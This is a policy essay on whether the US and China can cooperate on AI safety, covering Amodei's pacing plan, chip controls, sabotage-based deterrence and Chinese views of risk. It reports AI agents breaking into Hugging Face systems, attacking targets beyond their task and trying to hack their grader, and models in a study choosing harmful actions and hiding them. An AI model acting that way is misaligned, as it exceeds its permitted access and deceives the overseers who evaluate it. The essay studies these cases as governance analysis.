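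Someone could write a memo arguing the opposite, partly from MIRI's own sources. MIRI cites China's 2017 AI plan as early evidence of willingness to engage with the world, but the plan also set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and prompted the first American fears of a race. In the July 2026 speech that MIRI quotes, Xi also objected to "overstretching" national security (Fortune, 2026). MIRI also quotes the leaders of CnAISDA, the network presented abroad as China's AI safety institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government backed the network mainly to gain a place in global discussions, and that promoting innovation was its more immediate priority.

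A memo arguing the opposite could also cite Xi's 2025 instruction to "seize the initiative" in AI, and a prediction by Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, that whoever led in using agents and computing power would win in cybersecurity. That memo would look as convincing as MIRI's and have the same flaw.

Inferring a government's position from selected quotations can be misleading, as American statements show. A Chinese researcher could quote Amodei and Altman on slowing down, the letter on pacing signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, and Trump's remark that the country could put guardrails in place. Every quotation would be genuine, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the US government was ready to pause.

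To collect a fair sample, researchers would need to decide which texts to include before reading any of them. They might include every speech on AI by a member of the Party's top leadership since 2023, every national AI plan, and every public comment on risk by the heads of the ten leading developers. Two people who read Chinese would then classify each text separately, noting which danger it referred to, whether it was meant for a foreign or a domestic audience, and whether it proposed any limit on China's own developers.

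Researchers measuring Chinese concern about AI safety would also have to record what texts leave out. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. A collection of quotations would miss that omission. Classifying American texts in the same way would give a baseline for judging whether Chinese concern was unusually strong or weak.

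### The story of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Americans have misread China. Ó hÉigeartaigh says the story of a national race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States. In this view, the real race is among American companies, while Beijing pursues longer-term economic goals.

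Transformer, drawing on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how warnings about China have served the people who make them. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules.

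These examples give good reason to distrust companies that cite China when they ask for money or lighter regulation. But a self-serving claim can still be true, and Transformer accepts that some who make it have legitimate concerns. It also acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than their American rivals.

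Johnson's argument also doesn't depend on China racing toward superintelligence, because a company that wanted only better factory software could still overtake a competitor that had stopped. Some Americans justify taking large risks with safety by claiming that Beijing would make an all-out dash for world domination, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is more effective against that claim.

The argument also creates a difficulty for supporters of an agreement. Transformer says Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. If so, they have little reason to race toward superintelligence but also little reason to fear it. They might readily sign a ban on superintelligence if they weren't trying to build it. But MIRI's proposed computing limit would restrict much more, because DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computing as the limit allows.

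### Objections and replies

Critics say that Beijing can issue warnings without giving anything up. Supporters of an agreement mostly accept this and base their case on incentives and inspections instead. The Center for American Progress argues that talks require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, and MIRI designed its agreement for governments that expect each other to cheat. If the safeguards against cheating are good enough, the warnings matter mainly as a sign that Beijing might be willing to negotiate. McGuire thinks that no safeguards would be good enough, because nobody could verify an agreement.

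Beijing's record of broken promises makes verification more important. Brookings cites Xi's broken 2015 pledge not to militarize outposts in the South China Sea and China's failure to buy the American goods it promised to in a 2020 trade deal. CNAS (2026) adds a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but considers it a reason for vigilance, not for refusing to negotiate. Outsiders could see the missed purchases in trade figures and the military construction in satellite images. A secret training run would be harder to detect, so an AI agreement would need closer inspection than those promises did.

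Chinese state media have also set conditions for cooperation. Before the September talks, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from commercial competition, and to require outside audits of American companies before making demands of Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met. That seems generous, since its main example is an Illinois law that won't require audits until 2028.

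Another doubt is whether the scientists whom supporters quote have any power. Xiao acknowledges an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have the knowledge and governments make the decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) likewise finds that neither government has institutions that can test models and also have authority over national security and industry.

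Chinese academics sometimes shape the law. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes how a law professor, Zhang Xinbao, led work on a draft data protection law in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process. The law China adopted in 2021 resembled the draft in some respects. Limits on frontier AI would be harder for academics to secure, because they would conflict more directly with Beijing's plans for growth.

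McGuire's main objection is that Beijing wants talks in order to get American technology. The United States sent technical experts to the only previous official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire would tighten the controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24 months, and expects Beijing to bargain seriously only then.

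MacCarthy and Schonander answer that export controls should stay out of the talks, and McGuire agrees. China could not gain access to chips through an exchange of test methods. The talks could still create some pressure on US policy, though. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and if meetings were frequent, that request could become a constant reason to delay them. Washington could refuse the request and still hold the talks.

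The Geneva complaints show that China wanted chips, but it could also fear an AI disaster, just as the United States wants both a lead and guardrails. Another problem with McGuire's plan is that widening the lead would take time. The Center for American Progress wants talks now because it thinks AI may soon advance beyond human control.

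## Policies meant to work whatever rivals believe

McGuire wants a longer American lead before bargaining with Beijing, while the Center for American Progress wants bargaining to start now. Both positions depend on a prediction about how Chinese leaders will behave, which some other proposals try to avoid. Dario Amodei would use export controls to keep China behind while American companies slow down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would have governments threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. Others would start with safeguards that the United States can adopt alone and prepare for a possible later agreement.

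All of these proposals still need some belief about China, though usually a weaker one than "Beijing shares our concerns".

### Slowing down while keeping China behind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents acted as a swarm, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

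Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thinks that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
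2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

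The first two steps require nothing of China, but the third would have China coordinate on safety while the United States continues to deny it chips. The September essay urged Washington to keep powerful chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The November essay backed three bills on chips and chipmaking, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

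Chip denial is part of the plan because the American lead is too short to provide the time Amodei wants. Suppose American developers are four months ahead and take an extra year to reach a dangerous level of capability. Chinese developers would get there first unless they were delayed by at least eight months. Export controls are meant to cause that delay without Beijing's consent.

The dates in the essay make this harder. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that the measures would widen the American lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years", but he expected the dangerous swarm within a year. Controls that take years to work would protect a slowdown in 2027 much less than one in 2029, so an early slowdown would have to rely mostly on the lead that exists now.

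### The replies from Beijing and Washington

The Chinese government answered within two days. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also called on all parties to work together on AI.

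A Global Times editorial was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Global Times therefore rejected the plan without denying the danger behind it, although it may have mentioned the danger only to strengthen its case against exclusion.

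Chinese experts who spoke to Global Times mostly questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said a company can raise its valuation and political importance by presenting AI as decisive for national security. Some Americans also questioned his motives. People's Daily, citing the BBC, noted that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

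Trump rejected the plan because he objected to measures that would hold back the United States, whereas Beijing objected to those that would hold back China. The Straits Times reported that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with six large technology companies. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as reported in The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

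Trump's refusal is the more immediate obstacle. Anthropic can let in evaluators on its own, but American companies may need legal protection before agreeing to slow down together, and only the government can negotiate with Beijing.

### Whether chip denial rules out cooperation

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power, ABC News reported. The answer depends on what the United States wants from China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called combining cooperation with restrictions contradictory.

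The US can deny China chips and still cooperate with it modestly, because some cooperation helps China even if China stays behind. A government that fears a runaway AI system gains from hearing about an accident early, whoever controls the chips. Chip controls were still in force after the September summit, when Amodei praised the White House for steps toward an incident hotline with China.

A deal on pacing is different, because it could lock in each country's position. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He would threaten to restrict trade to win a deal that binds both sides, which makes sense only if Washington will lift the threat when Beijing agrees. Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls while it pursues coordination, which leaves American negotiators with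 little to offer on China's main complaint.

He could answer that China would still gain from an American slowdown that Beijing could verify, because the danger of an American accident would fall and the gap would grow more slowly. Whether that would be enough depends on how much Chinese leaders fear an accident compared with how much they mind being behind, and chip statistics don't measure either.

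Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a critique published the day after the essay, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might give up and negotiate, but it might also put far more money into its own program, try harder to steal American models, or attack the data centers that train them. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in the essay, because if AI may soon escape human control, a large American lead does not guarantee that Americans will control it.

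The plan has also given some Chinese engineers a reason to continue developing advanced AI. A day after the essay appeared, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a post that holding back would be pointless because other companies would develop their models anyway. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Speaker Johnson makes almost the same argument from the American side. Liu is only one engineer, but his post spread widely in China.

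On 6 December, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low", but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought it more realistic that democracies would restrain China with security measures and export controls, and that China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

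That second half assumes something about how China's leaders think, and supporters of an agreement assume nearly the same thing. Amodei's plan could succeed without that assumption if chip denial alone slowed China enough, which depends on factories and smuggling and which outsiders can partly check. If chip denial fell short, the plan would need Beijing to hold back by choice.

### How much slowing the companies have offered

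Anthropic announced steps of its own with the November essay. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

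These steps require some sacrifice from Anthropic but gain very little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their model relies on many uncertain assumptions, but a small effect is to be expected because Anthropic's smaller experiments and every other company's work continue during the delay.

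Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety research will take. Amodei hopes for one or two extra years, but Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the Communist Party seemed determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

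The longer a slowdown has to last, the more it depends on China's cooperation. The current American lead and tight chip controls might nearly be enough for a one-year slowdown, but no plausible lead would allow for ten years, so a slowdown that long would require Beijing's consent. People who disagree about whether to trust China may therefore be disagreeing mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe, and so how long a slowdown needs to be.

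Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on the day Amodei's second essay appeared, that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

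Such a limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought that companies could game it easily, and that it would push them toward reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

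The proposal would bind only the laboratories that joined, so Altman and Brockman need Chinese laboratories to join or to be unable to catch up. Once a Chinese laboratory released a model's weights, checking the model against the limit would be fairly easy, because anyone could run it on a chosen text and calculate its perplexity. Outsiders could not do this with models a company kept private.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

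Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the three published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They proposed a form of deterrence that they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. One country makes a bid for dominance through AI, for example with a crash program in which AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement.
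2. Its rivals expect to suffer whatever happens. If the program succeeds, the country could gain overwhelming military power. If the program gets out of control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the program before it is finished. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centers.
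4. The first country foresees all this and does not make the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this partly describes the existing situation, because large data centers are hard to hide and hard to defend. They want governments to make the situation more stable by agreeing on which acts of sabotage are more serious than others, building data centers far from cities, and sharing enough information to show that none of them is bidding for dominance. They also oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since China would notice it and react.

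Deterrence is attractive because it does not require Beijing to care about safety. A government interested only in its own power would still refuse to be dominated. Deterrence also restrains whichever country is ahead, currently the United States. Washington would have to accept that China could interrupt its most ambitious projects, so the proposal is unlikely to appeal to officials who want to win the AI race.

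The main objection is that governments might not recognize a bid for dominance. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research advances gradually, and no obvious moment separates ordinary progress from a crash program. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold develops this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies and satellites can track chips, buildings and power lines more easily than they can detect better algorithms. A rival could miss a real breakthrough and act too late, or mistake routine work for a bid for dominance and attack without cause.

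Events in 2026 partly test deterrence theory. In September Amodei wrote publicly that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, which is close to the program in the first step. The Chinese foreign ministry reportedly responded by complaining about fearmongering and did not threaten American data centers. Deterrence theory predicts alarm at about this point, so the public record counts somewhat against it. However, Beijing may not have believed Amodei, may have thought the danger still distant, or may have preferred to act in secret.

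The other serious worry is escalation, because bombing a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war between nuclear powers. A rival may not believe a threat that is too dangerous to carry out. Threats of cyberattack are more believable, but the attacks may only delay a program, and the attacker would have to repeat them while the victim improved its defenses and perhaps struck back. Sabotage also cannot stop people from using a model whose weights are already public.

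Supporters can reply that nuclear deterrence also worked with imperfect intelligence and disputed red lines. Uncertainty about when a rival will act can make a government more cautious, but it can also tempt the government to work faster and more secretly so that it finishes before anyone can respond. More information would reduce that temptation, but countries that could share so much about their data centers would already be close to an ordinary agreement.

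The proposal still depends on what Chinese leaders think, though not on whether they value safety. They must believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near, or they will have no reason to threaten anyone over it. They must also expect Washington to carry out its own threats, and prefer a world in which nobody dominates to a risky attempt to win. If Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, as Transformer reports, they might not fear an American bid for superintelligence or understand why Washington feared theirs.

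### Safeguards at home

Some measures make sense even for a government that can neither trust nor deter its rivals. In July 2026, two months before Amodei's first essay, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing frontier AI development. Their signatures make it harder to dismiss the idea as one executive's marketing, but they are not evidence of what Chinese companies would do.

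How much China's progress matters to a safeguard depends mainly on whether the safeguard delays American developers once or keeps slowing them down. If the law required six weeks of outside testing before each release, and developers kept working on the next model in the meantime, the American lead in publicly released models would shrink by six weeks, roughly a third of a four-month lead, and then stay the same. If a speed limit instead halved the pace of American progress while China's pace did not change, the four-month lead would be gone in eight months, and China would then pull further ahead every month.

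Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators mostly cause delays that don't grow over time, so Washington could require them without knowing Beijing's intentions. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The last two parts of Amodei's outline, the speed limit and the general pacing of the frontier, would cause losses that grow, so they need either Chinese restraint or effective chip controls.

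The September accord between the White House and six companies shows that even an administration opposed to slowing AI development will endorse measures that slow it only a little. Amodei notes that the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, so a company that falls behind can drop the precautions just when they matter most.

Other safeguards protect against models that somebody else has built. *The Launch Sequence* (Institute for Progress, 2025) collects several such projects, including proposals to rewrite old, vulnerable software in safer programming languages using AI, to protect AI developers against the most skilled state hackers, and to detect new diseases early. Repaired software resists an attack whether it comes from a Chinese intelligence agency, a criminal with an open-weight model or an American AI agent that has escaped its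 test. Open models lag behind the leading models in hacking ability, so defenders can treat the length of that lag as a rough deadline for each round of repairs.

The collection also includes work on hardware that could prove how a developer is using its chips without revealing its secrets. This technology may take years to develop, and negotiators cannot promise inspections that engineers don't know how to carry out, so there is reason to start before there is an agreement to check. Amodei makes a similar case for embedded evaluators, whom he calls the key to making any commitment verifiable. American companies could learn what evaluators need to see, and which secrets can still be protected, before anyone proposes the arrangement to Beijing.

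Working on all this commits the United States to very little, so it requires only a reasonable chance that Beijing will one day accept inspection. Even a 10 percent chance could justify a few years of engineering, because the expense is small compared with the harm of being unprepared.

Relying on domestic safeguards alone requires the much stronger belief that either Chinese developers are careful enough to avoid a catastrophe or American defenses could contain one. American law cannot stop a Chinese developer from losing control of its own system, and such a system could reach American networks within minutes. Lifland's group would also object to merely preparing for an agreement, which may come too late to limit dangerous systems if they are only a year or two away.

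## What Chinese developers and scientists say about risk

Almost every policy discussed so far would be easier to implement if the people building advanced AI in China thought it was dangerous. Several prominent Chinese scientists say it is, and some have said so for years. But they can mostly only advise the government and the companies that decide what to build next. The heads of the companies that build China's strongest models have said much less about the danger.

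### Company leaders

The best evidence of what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks about AI is a talk he gave to investors in May 2026, a transcript of which leaked in July. Li and Wen (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article in a Chinese business newspaper, that an investor in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript was genuine. But Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published the text, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that speech-recognition software had produced it without marking who was speaking.

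Liang said DeepSeek's goal was AGI and described progress toward it as a staircase. Step-by-step reasoning came in 2025 and agents in 2026, and the next step is a model that keeps learning after training. After that, Liang expects a "singularity", when a model with nearly all human abilities researches and builds its own successor. Robots that do housework and care for old people would follow.

This is recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down and Liang treated as a stage in the plan. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* pointed out that the dangers of AGI never came up in nearly four hours.

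Liang talked a great deal about "restraint", but he meant commercial restraint, not caution about AI risk. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, doesn't fight for users and gives its models away. Liang said this restraint made DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI. According to Huxiu's summary, he also plans to release the company's strongest future models openly.

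Liang's silence about disaster is only weak evidence that he isn't worried, because a founder talking to investors has little reason to dwell on it. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Liang and Tang Jie of Z.ai had both recently discussed AGI publicly and emphasized safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao quoted neither of them, and the description fits Tang much better than it fits Liang's leaked talk.

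Tang told employees in an internal letter that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term profit. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026), which relied on the Chinese outlet LatePost, listed his four technical priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". Tang also named mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models reach decisions internally, as a major direction for safety research. He was writing to his own staff, so he was probably not trying to impress foreigners, although founders know that such letters leak. Tang wants both models that train themselves and much stronger safety work, a combination also found at American companies.

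Zhang Peng, the company's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030, but probably not in all, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. An executive who expects superintelligence to come slowly has less reason to accept limits now, even if he agrees that it would be dangerous.

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, spoke in Liang's place at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reported that Chen expected a "honeymoon period" of three to five years, followed by growing unemployment. He said technology companies should then act as "whistle-blowers" about lost jobs, and within 10 to 20 years as "guardians" of human safety. Chen said AI might surpass human intellect, but he worried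 mainly about what would happen to society when people no longer had work.

A year later another DeepSeek engineer, Gao Xi, said the company had released software to help AGI arrive sooner. Gao described the opponent in AI competition as "the passing time", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*.

Public warnings about catastrophic risk from the heads of the AI teams at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are hard to find. Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Yao Shunyu of Tencent joined Tang at a January 2026 conference on AGI, which ChinaTalk covered in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. According to the newsletter ChinAI's summary, a discussion among the leaders of the Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu teams was about technical trends and how China compares with the United States.

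Some researchers at Chinese AI developers work on safety. In January 2025, a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a method for supervising models that are more capable than their supervisor. Two strong models debate each other, and a weaker model learns from the debate how to judge them.

### Scientists

Chinese scientists have been much more direct. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, he named three kinds of risk from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his team's work on automatic safety testing, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026).

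Researchers at two institutes that Yao leads have run experiments on loss of control. They and their colleagues tested 12 language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Many of the models chose harmful actions without malicious prompting and then tried to hide them. Models with stronger reasoning abilities often behaved worse.

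Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences comes closest to the Western case for pacing. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), he said that training a model on human feedback, a standard way of teaching it human values, would probably fail with a superintelligence. He said developers should not lower guardrails because they fear losing capability, and that it was better "to slow down a bit", but he proposed no specific limit on any Chinese company. The interviewer was a commentator at People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Chinese state media will therefore print a call to slow down when it comes from a Chinese scientist and does not involve holding China back.

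Zhou Bowen has more institutional power. He directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the standards committee. He argues that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, which he calls the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. At the working group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. One of his vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the group probably has to deal with political security (*anquan*) as well.

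Two older scientists were worried before most officials were. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay by the researcher Karson Elmgren, traces their views over time:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that could improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people but was not sure whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear.
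- Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI systems while these were still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

Elmgren takes their concern seriously but finds much of the thinking vague. For example, Zhou's plan for safe AGI includes mechanistic interpretability as if it were a finished technique, although nobody can yet do it reliably for large models. BAAI has also produced little safety research, despite Huang's warnings.

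Chinese and Western scientists have also signed warnings together, mainly through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Liang's "singularity" could break that rule, depending on how much control people kept over each new version. In July 2025, participants signed another statement, the Shanghai Consensus, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* covers. Joint statements avoid some of the ambiguity of *anquan* because both groups have agreed on wording that specifies the danger. But the organizers invite scientists who are already interested in the problem, so the signatures can't show how common these views are in China or the West.

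Extreme concern about AI was probably a minority position in China in 2024. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that Chinese scholars and policymakers discussed dangers such as deception and self-replication, and that an "influential minority" of scholars worried about human survival. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a later report that AGI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Experts like these disagree with Zeng more about how urgent the danger is than about whether it is real, and people who think it is distant are unlikely to support costly limits today.

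### What the companies promised

Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Two other Chinese startups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. American signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

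The Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 overlaps heavily with the Seoul commitments. Its 17 signatories agreed to maintain safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent, allow outside oversight, and study the risks of frontier systems, especially agents and robots. But Concordia AI notes that the Seoul text puts more emphasis on defining critical thresholds. If a company with a safety team tested a model carefully, found that the danger exceeded its own threshold and released the model anyway, it would break the Seoul commitments but not clearly break the Chinese pledge.

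Both pledges are voluntary. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank that works closely with the industry alliance behind the Chinese pledge, asked signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by March 2025. It pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. The people running the pledge therefore had Western ideas of frontier risk in mind, whatever else they meant by *anquan*.

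*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had kept their commitments by October 2025, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". It also reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second, slightly stronger version of the Chinese pledge in July 2025. A reader who commented on the article disputed this, saying that the second version was only the alliance's plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first pledge. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

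### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

Many of the scientists above belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to the work of a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. In 2023 leading Chinese figures took part in the first international AI safety summit, in Britain, and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This made the subject more respectable in Beijing. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes, and the Chinese group wanted a counterpart that could talk to them. The group launched CnAISDA in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris.

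CnAISDA has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which carry out AI research
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which are government-affiliated think tanks

The network's leaders include Yao, Zeng, Zhou and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, introduced it in Paris. He is known more for connecting scientists with officials than for dramatic warnings, which may make him more influential than some of the people who give such warnings.

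None of the network's founders is a commercial developer. The industry think tank is a surprising member because it has done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent economic development. The network's Chinese name, unlike its English one, puts "development" before "safety".

CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and, unlike the UK's AI Security Institute, does not itself test frontier models. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government supports it, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

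Some members do test models themselves, though not always for the dangers that worry Yao. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. The update for early 2025, ChinAI noted, reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

In July 2026 CnAISDA still described itself as a "collaborative network". That month it held the meeting where Yao spoke, which drew more than 70 participants, including visitors from Britain and the United States. Contact with Americans had become harder in March 2025, when the US government put BAAI on the Entity List. The listing gives American researchers a reason to be cautious, though it does not forbid scientific conversation.

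### Surveys of students and the public

Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) conducted the most detailed survey in April 2024, questioning 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, China's two leading universities. They compared the answers with American polls by YouGov, Rethink Priorities, Ipsos and Harris-MITRE, most of which were at least a year older.

| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
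|---|---|---|
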